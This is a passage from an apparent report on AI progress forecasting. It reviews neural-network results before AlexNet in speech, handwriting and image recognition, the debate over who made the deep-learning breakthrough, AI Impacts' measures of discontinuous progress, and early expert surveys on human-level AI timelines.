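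Most other changes saved the same proportion of compute at every size, usually less than half. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes, the transformer and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from, account for 88% of the total gain by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, since the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million weights. The researchers also admit that LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It reports that the most important advances tended to depend on scale, and that scale-dependent advances "at best did nothing" for a small test model.

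*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributed about a fifth of the gains from better methods to the transformer, but warned that this might be too low. Gundlach and colleagues later put the share at 72%. The question is still open, partly because many studies assume that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main estimate and leaves a direct test to future work.

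The transformer also provides a rough test of the data explanation. Wissner-Gross suggested in his essay for Edge that the algorithms and hardware needed to write long compositions and pass standard exams might already exist, and that only the right datasets were missing. The transformer appeared a year later, and the language models that later did these things used both it and far more compute than anyone was using in 2016.

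Rectified units may also help mainly at larger scale, since they were crucial to AlexNet but made no real difference to Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network. If so, slow computers delayed the discovery of good methods as well as their use, and part of the delay attributed to missing methods was due to hardware.

This does not work for every method. Dropout helped even the tiny digit-reading network, so a researcher who thought of it in 1989 could have seen the benefit on a workstation. Probably nobody had the idea, or nobody thought it was worth waiting several times as long for each run.

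### Why one ingredient can improve for decades without visible results

No single ingredient was clearly the last. Affordable computing power and a large enough set of photographs both arrived around 2009, and the remaining methods followed within three years, once researchers could try them on large networks. Hooker argues that a breakthrough needs every ingredient at once, and calls this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark about happy families.

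Economists call inputs complements when more of one makes the others more valuable. Suppose a program's score is the product of the percentages of the necessary computing power, data and methods that its makers have. Computing power doubles every two years until there is enough, a large dataset appears in year 10, and better methods appear in year 12.

| Year | Computing power | Data | Methods | Score |
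|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 5% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 5% | 50% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 25% | 5% | 50% | 0.63% |
| 6 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 1.25% |
| 8 | 100% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first eight years, computing power grows 16-fold and the score rises by 2.3 percentage points. The dataset then adds 47.5 points at once. The same dataset would have added only three points in year 0, because the computers were too slow to use it. The large gain required both the dataset and faster computers, but anyone looking back would be tempted to credit whichever arrived last.

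The early scores are too small for an observer to notice, in practice, that they double every two years. On a test of 1,000 images, the score rises from about two correct answers in year 0 to three in year 2, which looks like luck.

Real ingredients don't multiply this neatly. In Karpathy's digit reader, better methods and more data each helped less when the other was already there. But that network was right 96% of the time before either improvement. Shortages hide progress most when several ingredients are far from sufficient, as they were for recognizing photographs in the 1990s.

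A steady rise in one input is therefore a poor leading indicator by itself. Computing power in the table grows just as fast from year 0 to year 2 as from year 6 to year 8, so its growth rate doesn't indicate how far away the jump is. Ordinary processors became between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster from 1989 to 2009, and over the same period most computer vision researchers came to consider neural networks obsolete.

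## Which results before October 2012 pointed to the change?

Results on actual tasks were a better sign of the coming change than growth in computing power or data. From 2009 on, neural networks began to beat established methods at recognising handwriting, speech and traffic signs. The earliest of these results came more than three years before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

### Speech recognition

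Most speech recognition systems of the 2000s still used hidden Markov models, as IBM had decades earlier. These systems treat each speech sound as a short series of states and calculate how well every state fits each fraction of a second of the recording. They usually did this with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the sounds belonging to a state as a sum of bell curves.

A neural network can do this job instead. It takes a short stretch of sound a and gives a probability for each state s. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

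P(a | s) = P(s | a) × P(a) / P(s)

P(a) is the same for every state, so the program can ignore it and divide the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives two states a probability of 0.3 each, but one makes up 10% of speech and the other 1%. Their scores are 3 and 30, so the rarer state fits the sound ten times better. The rest of the system can stay the same, so it is easy to compare the network with the mixture model.

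In December 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton of the University of Toronto presented their first results with a speech recognition network pretrained layer by layer. Their workshop paper, *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, used TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences in which a program has to identify the individual speech sounds. They used a graphics processor to train the network on recordings of 462 speakers, then tested it on 24 others. It got 23.0% of the sounds wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method.

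This was a weak signal. Adding layers beyond about four did not reduce the error, and tripling the number of units per layer left it at about 23.5%. Conventional methods were also improving. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that another group made a similar gain on TIMIT at about the same time, using techniques from large commercial-style systems. They also warn that improvements on TIMIT do not necessarily carry over to larger tasks.

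A year later, the Toronto group lowered its error rate to 20.5%, then the lowest published figure for systems that do not adapt to the speaker (Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues, 2010, *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*).

The next task, recognizing spoken searches from mobile phones, was much harder because the recordings had background noise, music and a variety of accents. At a conference in May 2011, George Dahl of Toronto and three Microsoft researchers reported that their new system made mistakes in 30.4% of sentences, compared with 36.2% for their strongest conventional system, a relative reduction of 16% (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2011).

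A follow-up experiment on the same task compared labelled with unlabelled data. Doubling the labelled recordings from 24 to 48 hours raised the share of correct sentences from 69.6% to 71.7%. Using the extra recordings only for pretraining, without their labels, raised it to just 69.8%. Raina's group at Stanford had hoped in 2009 that huge networks would learn from unlabelled images. The speech result suggested that a large labelled collection such as ImageNet might be more useful than unlabelled images.

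The most impressive speech result came in August 2011, when Seide, Li and Yu's *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* reported tests on Switchboard, a standard benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. Deep neural networks cut the share of words transcribed wrongly from 27.4% to 18.5%. A conventional system reached 18.6%, but it needed 2,000 hours of training speech instead of 309, adapted to each speaker and went over the recording several times.

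The Switchboard experiments also showed how much adding layers reduced the error. A network with one hidden layer and 45 million adjustable numbers had an error of 25.7%, only slightly better than the mixture model. A network with about the same number spread over seven hidden layers had an error of 19.6%. Smaller refinements accounted for the remaining improvement, and pretraining lowered the error by less than one percentage point. Speech researchers had tried networks with a single hidden layer about twenty years earlier and found the gains too small to justify switching.

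Researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM then wrote a joint paper covering five large speech tasks. The networks did better on all five. They made about a third fewer errors on Switchboard, but only 9% fewer on YouTube videos and 7% fewer on broadcast news (17.5% compared with 18.8%). On Google's voice input, their error rate was 12.3%, compared with 16.0% for a conventional system trained on much more speech. The paper appeared in November 2012, a month after AlexNet's victory, so it was too late to be an early sign, but the Switchboard and phone-search results had been public since 2011.

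### Handwriting and traffic signs

Much of the early progress on images came from the laboratory of Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland. In July 2009 Alex Graves, who had done his doctorate there, won three contests in reading connected handwriting, in Arabic, French and Persian. He used the LSTM, which Schmidhuber and Hochreiter had introduced in the 1990s.

In March 2010 the Lugano group trained networks of five different shapes on one graphics card to recognize the handwritten digits of MNIST (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*).

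| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best earlier error rate was 0.39%, which is only four more errors on a test set of 10,000 digits, so the improvement could easily be luck. The group's method was more informative. The group trained plain networks, with no convolutional layers or pretraining, from random weights by ordinary backpropagation, which many researchers believed could not work in deep networks. They slightly distorted the training digits before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The graphics card made training about 40 times faster. Without it, the best network would have taken around six months to train.

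In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) lowered the record error rate on the MNIST benchmark further, to 0.31%, by combining several networks. They noted that the last substantial improvement by anyone else had come seven years earlier.

The German traffic sign contest of 2011 was a fairer test, because the organisers withheld the labels of the test images and other teams competed. They filmed about ten hours of driving around Germany and cut out 51,840 pictures of signs in 43 classes (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012, *Man vs. Computer*). The car had usually filmed each sign many times as it approached, so they put all the pictures of one physical sign in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a program could have scored well by remembering a particular sign. More than 20 teams took part in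 the online stage, and the final was held at a neural network conference in the summer of 2011.

The organisers also split the test pictures among 32 volunteers, about 400 each, and showed every picture in its original size and in two enlarged versions. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the results, the volunteers misclassified 1.16% of the pictures on average, compared with 0.54% for the Lugano group's committee of convolutional networks. The next best programs were a convolutional network by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun, with 1.69%, and a method that combines many decision trees, with 3.86%.

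By these figures, only the Lugano entry beat the human average, although Stallkamp and his colleagues conclude that convolutional networks outperformed people. An average includes people who were careless or got a difficult batch, so the organisers ran a second experiment in which the best of eight candidates classified the whole test set. Convolutional networks clearly outperformed the other programs. Two groups had entered them independently, and both made less than half as many errors as the best other method.

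In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported results with very similar networks on several datasets. One was a collection of handwritten Chinese characters with 3,755 categories and about 940,000 training images, nearly as many images as in the ImageNet contest. The networks reduced the error on it from 10.0% to 6.5%. Earlier methods had all measured features that researchers had chosen, while the networks learned directly from the pixels.

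The other was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs of things such as animals and planes. The error fell from 18.5% to 11.2%, a reduction of 39%. AlexNet would beat the runner-up on ImageNet by about the same proportion eight months later. Some of the gain came from averaging eight networks, but single networks trained on the original images already had an average error of 15.9%. This was probably the best warning available at the time to someone interested in photographs.

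### Cell membranes, cats and drugs

The Lugano group won another contest in May 2012, for tracing the membranes of nerve cells in electron microscope images. Biologists want to map how nerve cells connect, but tracing the cells by hand takes far too long. The group's network classified each pixel as membrane or not, based on the square of the image centered on that pixel.

In June 2012 a team from Google and Stanford presented a network trained on 16,000 processor cores, using 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its units learned to respond strongly to cats' faces. Newspapers liked this result, but another test in the same paper was more relevant to forecasters. After further training with labels, the network sorted ImageNet pictures into about 20,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, a relative improvement of 70% over the previous best. It still misclassified most of the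 pictures, and few laboratories could have afforded the computers.

The pharmaceutical company Merck ran a contest at about the same time as ImageNet's. Teams received numerical descriptions of molecules and predicted how strongly each molecule would act on 15 biological targets. A Toronto team that included Dahl and Hinton won with neural networks, despite having no special knowledge of the chemistry. The win suggested that AlexNet's success was not specific to images, but it could not have helped anyone predict AlexNet, because the contest closed in mid-October 2012, days after Krizhevsky's talk in Florence.

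### What did the early results have in common?

The table lists the results in order, with the lead time from each to October 2012. For traffic signs, the earlier figure comes from the best entry in the same contest that was not a neural network.

| Date and venue | Task | Method | Error before and after | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009, ICDAR | Handwriting in three languages | LSTM | Won three contests | 39 months |
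| December 2009, NIPS workshop | Speech sounds (TIMIT) | Pretrained deep network | 24.4% → 23.0% | 34 months |
| March 2010, technical paper | Digits (MNIST) | Plain deep network | 0.39% → 0.35% | 31 months |
| May 2011, ICASSP | Spoken phone searches | Pretrained deep network | 36.2% → 30.4% | 17 months |
| August 2011, Interspeech | Telephone calls (Switchboard) | Pretrained deep network | 27.4% → 18.5% | 14 months |
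| August 2011, IJCNN | Traffic signs | Convolutional networks | 3.86% → 0.54% | 14 months |
| February 2012, technical report | Tiny photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional networks | 18.5% → 11.2% | 8 months |
| May 2012, ISBI | Cell membranes | Convolutional networks | Won the contest | 5 months |
| June 2012, ICML | ImageNet, about 20,000 categories | Mostly unlabelled training | About 91% → 84% | 4 months |
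| October 2012, Kaggle | Drug activity | Deep networks | Won the contest | None |

A table like this is easy to compile in hindsight, but an observer at the time could have noticed that these results had some features in common.

The networks did well on tasks that had little in common. A quirk of digits that helped a method recognize them would not help it transcribe a telephone call. The references in *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification* (2013) show that by then the Lugano group's work ranged from recognizing Chinese characters to detecting dividing cells in breast cancer tissue. The details differed from task to task, but each system learned its own features in several layers.

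Many of the winners were also outsiders to the task. The Toronto group came from machine learning rather than speech research, and its Merck team beat specialists in predicting drug activity. When newcomers beat specialists, the specialists' accumulated knowledge is probably less of an advantage than it used to be. The Switchboard result, however, came from Microsoft's own speech researchers. In a way that was stronger evidence, because they knew how to build a good conventional system for comparison.

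Larger networks often, but not always, did better, which mattered because graphics cards were improving quickly. The digit error fell as the number of weights grew from 1.3 to 12.1 million, but the network with nine hidden layers did worse than the one with five. Adding layers helped a great deal on Switchboard, but on TIMIT it helped very little beyond the fourth layer. TIMIT may have been too small for bigger networks to help.

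### Reasons for doubt

Almost all the images were tiny. The Lugano networks took inputs of 48 by 48 pixels or less, whereas AlexNet took 224 by 224, about 22 times as many pixels. The traffic sign contest also gave the teams pictures in which someone had already marked the sign's edges. Ordinary photographs don't come with such marks, and the object may be partly hidden, such as a dog behind a sofa.

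Success with digits was a particularly poor guide to progress in other kinds of image recognition. LeCun's networks had read digits well in the 1990s, but little followed elsewhere in the field for more than a decade. Anyone who remembered this had good reason not to take a new MNIST record as a sign of wider progress. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* similarly notes that small datasets are enough for simple recognition tasks, but that objects in realistic settings vary so much that learning to recognise them takes far more images.

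The rival methods in computer vision were also still improving. Systems with hand-designed features led the main competitions in the annual PASCAL VOC contest through 2012. Some of the best treated an object as a set of parts whose relative positions could shift slightly, as a bicycle's wheels and frame do when seen from different angles. Researchers had improved on the winning entry from the 2010 ImageNet contest, on the same images, by using Fisher vectors, which summarise how the small details of a picture differ from those of a typical picture. In early 2012, the previous two years of results gave an observer reason to expect this progress to continue.

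The successful groups also disagreed about how to train a deep network, so someone convinced that neural networks were about to succeed could still have chosen the wrong method. The Toronto group pretrained its speech networks one layer at a time and reported that this always helped on TIMIT. The Lugano group set its records without pretraining. Google's team had put most of its effort into learning without labels.

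By the end of 2011, the Switchboard result was a good reason to expect neural networks to spread through speech recognition. The evidence that they would also succeed at recognizing photographs was much weaker. The CIFAR-10 result in February 2012 and the Google network in June strengthened it, but only a few months before October.

### Did the breakthrough come in 2010 and 2011?

Schmidhuber has long argued that his laboratory made the breakthrough in deep learning in 2010 and 2011, before AlexNet. In his account, the lab's 2010 record in digit recognition showed that plain backpropagation on graphics cards could train deep networks, and in 2011 convolutional networks trained the same way began winning image contests, with better-than-human results on traffic signs.

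AlexNet's basic approach was not new, and its designers knew of earlier work that used it. In February 2012 Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano wrote that, given enough labelled data, their networks did not need pretraining, and that fast code for graphics cards had made training practical. AlexNet's designers explained their own success in much the same way. They also compared the way they split their network between two cards with the Lugano group's "columnar" design, and cited the group's work on altering training images.

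The Lugano group was not the first to run neural networks on graphics cards either. Its 2010 paper cites several earlier efforts, including a 2009 convolutional network that ran about a hundred times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. Convolutional networks go back to Fukushima and LeCun. If AlexNet deserves less credit because of earlier demonstrations, so does the Lugano group.

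In a later epilogue to their paper, AlexNet's designers give much of the credit to the pioneers who spent years developing convolutional networks, but say that Fei-Fei Li's group supplied "the essential missing ingredient", a labelled dataset large enough to show what the networks could do. That explanation is reasonable for full-sized photographs in a thousand categories, but it gives too little weight to the earlier results, since the Lugano group made a proportionally similar gain on CIFAR-10 without ImageNet.

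The disagreement is partly about the word "breakthrough". Schmidhuber is right that it came before October 2012 if it means showing that deep networks trained on graphics cards could beat the best rival methods on several kinds of image. But his group had not shown that its networks could recognise objects in ordinary photographs well enough to change computer vision, which is another possible meaning of the word. It did not enter the ImageNet contest in 2011 or 2012, so nobody knows how its networks would have done. They would at least have needed larger inputs, because 120 breeds of dog are very hard to tell apart at 48 by 48 pixels.

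## Was 2012 a sudden jump or a continuation of trends?

Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the ImageNet contest, call 2012 a "turning point", but under their chart of winning results they write of "a steady reduction of error every year". Both descriptions can be defended, because whether 2012 was a sudden jump depends on how progress is measured.

### How many years of progress was AlexNet worth?

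The table gives the contest's winning top-5 errors. The figures up to 2014 leave out entries that used extra training images, and the last figure comes from the 2017 winners' paper, *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017).

| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
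| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 1.3 (in two years) | 37% (in two years) |

The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, compared with 2.4 points the year before. AlexNet's improvement therefore equaled about four years of progress at the 2011 pace.

Counting in points treats a fall from 50% to 49% as equal to a fall from 2% to 1%, although the second one halves the number of mistakes. With the logarithm of the error, equal proportional cuts count equally:

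ln(25.8 / 16.4) / ln(28.2 / 25.8) = 0.453 / 0.089 = 5.1

On this measure AlexNet brought about five years of progress.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to help forecast AI, did the same calculations but subtracted the year that passed between the two contests, so its results are three and four years. It also measured the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of images a program classifies per mistake. That number rose from 3.5 to 3.9 in 2011 and to 6.1 in 2012, which puts AlexNet six years ahead of the trend. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years on any of the three measures.

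A ten-year discontinuity was impossible on the first measure. The winner would have needed to make 11 years of progress in one year, or 11 × 2.4 = 26.4 percentage points, and the error was only 25.8% to begin with. A ten-year discontinuity was possible on the other two measures, but it required cutting the error to about 9.7% on the logarithmic measure and 13.3% on the reciprocal one, and AlexNet reached neither.

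### How reliable is a trend from two contests?

AI Impacts admits that two earlier contests leave the shape of the curve "entirely ambiguous". Its slope is nearly as uncertain, because the earlier rate of progress is estimated only from the difference between two winning scores.

The Xerox team that won in 2011 had come second in 2010, with an error of 33.6%. If the 2010 winner had not entered that year, the best error would have fallen by 7.8 points in 2011. At that rate, AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement would have equalled only about 14 months of progress.

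A different baseline makes 2012 look like a sudden jump instead. Without AlexNet, the best error that year would have been 26.2%, so systems using hand-designed features had cut the error by only two percentage points in two years. At that rate, AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points equalled nearly ten years of progress, or nearly 13 if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error. Nobody could have known this baseline before the 2012 contest, but it is arguably the better guide to how far computer vision would have got without neural networks.

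The changes to the categories matter less, although the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 in 2011 alone. On the 2010 images, which did not change, the lowest error rate fell by 2.5 percentage points before AlexNet and by another 8.7 with it. The second drop was about three and a half times the first, close to the ratio of 3.9 calculated from the winning scores.

### Jumps in other technologies

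AI Impacts studied AlexNet as one of many technologies that might have advanced suddenly. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump in the same way:

discontinuity = (new record − last record) / earlier progress per year − years since the last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because this measure subtracts the elapsed time, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once has no discontinuity.

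AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new point plainly broke with it. AlexNet would have had trouble qualifying as robust whatever its score, because the trend before it was so short.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had a jump of at least 100 years. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

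| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | Late 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
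| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

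These events have no single common cause, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out several recurring features. One is a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes got faster every few years without affecting the transatlantic record. When they had the range to cross, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the record jumped by 16 years of progress in one day.

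The missile is a stricter case because an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, so the first missile that could do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

Several of the ten events also introduced a new kind of technology. Telegraph cables replaced ships as carriers of messages, and nuclear fission replaced chemical reactions. Others excelled at something that was not really their main purpose. The *Great Eastern* was exceptionally large but apparently never filled its holds, and the Paris Gun had an exceptionally long range but was accurate enough only to hit a city. Across the whole survey, trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other trends averaged 0.7.

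AlexNet resembles the transatlantic flight in some ways. Neural networks had been improving on digits and tiny pictures, but this progress did not show in the ImageNet results until the networks could handle large photographs. A forecaster would have had to follow the networks' own record instead of the contest's, as Grace suggests for rockets. But every contestant was trying to lower the error rate, and jumps were rarer on measures that people were directly trying to improve. The ratings of the best chess programs, for example, had no jump equal to ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

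The survey doesn't measure how often technologies jump in general. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and calls its frequencies a loose upper bound. The size of each jump also depends on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if the *Great Eastern* is measured against that curve, its jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13.

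### A faster pace after 2012

A jump is different from a change in the rate of progress. The ship *Great Eastern* was a jump in size with no lasting change in pace, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The land speed record began rising much faster at about the time of the first jet-powered cars, going from 1.8 miles an hour each year to 164, but no record was ten years ahead of the trend across all records.

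Jumps and sharp changes in the pace of progress often come together. Grace counts 15 trends whose pace changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is likely.

ImageNet looks more like the land speed records than the *Great Eastern*. The winning error fell by more percentage points in 2012 than in any other year of the contest, but 2012 was also the first of four years with similar proportional cuts, and those in 2014 and 2015 were larger. Between 2011 and 2015 the error fell by an average of 39% a year, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011. At the 2010–2011 rate, it would have reached its 2015 level in about 2033.

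In October 2012, nobody could have told from the scores alone whether the contest had seen a single jump or the first year of a faster trend. AI Impacts assumes a faster pace only after two surprising results in a row, and the second came in 2013. The winning error that year was 11.7%, when a return to the old pace would have made it 14% or 15%.

To compare programs with people, AI Impacts also asked five untrained people to do the ImageNet task. Their median error was 19%, which AlexNet beat in 2012. The best trained person on record had an error of 5.1%, which a network beat in 2015. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) therefore estimates that programs took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level and another three to pass the trained one. The three-year figure is fairly reliable, but the 14-year figure is not, because it starts with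 LeCun's 1998 digit reader, which nobody tested on photographs, and because five people are a very small sample.

### Other measures

Object detection had a clearer break than classification. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) reports that results on the PASCAL VOC benchmark had "plateaued in the last few years". The benchmark's standard score, mean average precision, rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The paper's convolutional network scored 53.3%, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best, or at least 12 percentage points.

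If scores had been rising by half a point a year, that gain would equal more than 24 years of progress. If they had not been rising at all, AI Impacts' formula would divide by zero. The same gain counts as more years when earlier progress was slower, so AlexNet's modest figure partly reflects the fairly good progress that hand-designed features made in 2011.

The ImageNet contest added its detection task only in 2013, so there is no earlier trend to compare the results with. The winning score rose from 22.6% that year to 43.9% in 2014. Some of the gain came from more training data, but when the organisers measured its effect on particular systems, they found gains of only one to four points in each case. They credit most of the rest to better methods.

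In speech recognition, the comparable drop came in August 2011, when deep networks cut errors in transcribing telephone conversations by about a third. Growth in training compute sped up from about 2010, with no visible break in 2012, and AlexNet was not unusually large for its time. The change therefore came a year or two earlier in speech recognition and computing power than in image recognition.

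### Performance, pace and belief

Opinion changed faster than any of these measures. One of the six teams in the 2012 contest used a deep neural network, and a year later the great majority of 24 teams did. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says that most vision researchers had assumed a network could never learn to classify ordinary photographs from labelled examples alone, and it calls the change of mind "overdue". The winning team wrote this account four years later, but the speech and traffic-sign results of 2011 partly support it.

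Beliefs can therefore jump when performance has been improving for some time, if one result makes people notice. This change in belief caused some of the faster progress after 2012. The number of teams rose from six to 36 in two years, and more researchers with more graphics cards probably found better designs sooner than the Toronto group would have alone.

A useful indicator would mainly have had to predict the change in pace. Suppose a forecaster in 2011 had known what AlexNet would score but expected the old pace to resume afterwards. Their forecast for 2015 would have been an error of about 9% if they assumed a constant yearly drop in percentage points, or nearly 13% if they assumed a constant proportional drop. The actual figure was 3.57%. Knowing about the jump would have helped for a year or so, but after that the forecast would have been badly wrong.

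By the end of 2012, the change in belief was easier to predict than the change in pace, because AlexNet's victory came about a year before it. Predicting the change in pace required evidence that neural networks would keep improving as they grew larger. Before 2012 that evidence was mixed, because larger or deeper networks had done better on some tasks but not on others.

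## What did experts and forecasters expect before 2012?

In 2012 Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked specialists how far their own fields had come and whether progress was speeding up. After a conference on probability methods in AI, he wrote in *AI Progress Estimate* that this part of the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. The few other veterans he asked there roughly agreed. In October, the month of Krizhevsky's talk in Florence, Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, and by December Murray Shanahan had estimated 10% for knowledge representation, and neither had noticed any acceleration.

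The whole sample for 2012 was Hanson, two named specialists and "a few" others. The fields they named did not include speech or object recognition, where neural networks were gaining.

At 5–10% every twenty years, the rest of the distance would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded more loosely that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. These estimates depend far more on the answer about acceleration than on the percentages. If the distance covered had begun to double every five years, 5% would have become 100% in about 22 years.

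Hanson kept asking people, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later updated) lists 14 named respondents up to 2017. Its summary still counts only one who had seen acceleration, but its table now has four. The earliest was Aaron Dollar, who worked on robotic grasping and answered in 2014. David Kelley said in 2015 that big data analysis had sped up only in the last two or three years. In 2016, Henry Kautz (for language) and Jeff Legault (for robotics) both said the acceleration had come in the last five years. Hanson asked most people only once, so some may have noticed earlier. But in this small sample, specialists seem to have noticed changes in pace some time after they began.

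AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's method to his own survey and to a larger one from 2016. The answers to his survey imply a wait of 372 years for human-level AI, while those to the larger survey imply 36.

### Surveys that asked for a date

Other researchers asked directly when AI would match people. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants at a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The survey covered four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing like a person, doing third-grade schoolwork, producing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human ability. For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

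They also asked which technical approach would work. Neural networks were on the list, but no specific approach had strong support, according to the magazine summary *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). Probability theory got the most votes, and most participants preferred to combine several approaches.

Most participants thought that even an extra $100 billion a year in funding would make little difference, and several thought it would slow the work down. Some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had put a great deal of money into one approach and failed. That was a reasonable lesson to draw in 2009, but the participants' judgment looks poor now because higher spending explains most of the growth in training compute since 2010.

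Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey between November 2012 and May 2013, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
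| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These medians exclude "never" answers, which made up 4% of the replies for a 50% chance and 17% for a 90% chance.

In most surveys of this kind, the participants were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, mainly people who were not AI scientists, or people the researchers could easily reach. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, finds only one group without any of these problems, the most-cited authors. But only 29 of the 100 replied, and the other 71 may have had different views.

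Müller and Bostrom's question about methods is a better guide to whether experts expected deep learning than the dates respondents gave. Respondents could select any number of approaches. Cognitive science ranked first at 47.9%, and neural networks ranked fourth at 39.6%, just ahead of faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). The first invitations went out a month after AlexNet won, but its victory had not yet made neural networks the favourite. The respondents were considering human-level machines, though, so someone could have expected neural networks to do well at ImageNet without expecting them to lead to AGI.

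The dates also fit badly with the progress that Hanson's specialists reported. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, points out that experts expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, although most subfields had apparently covered only 5–10% of the distance in the last twenty. She suggests that Hanson's small sample may have happened to cover slow subfields. An observer could have got an answer of decades by asking experts for a date, or of centuries by asking about past progress and extrapolating.

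### Moravec and the computers AI researchers actually had

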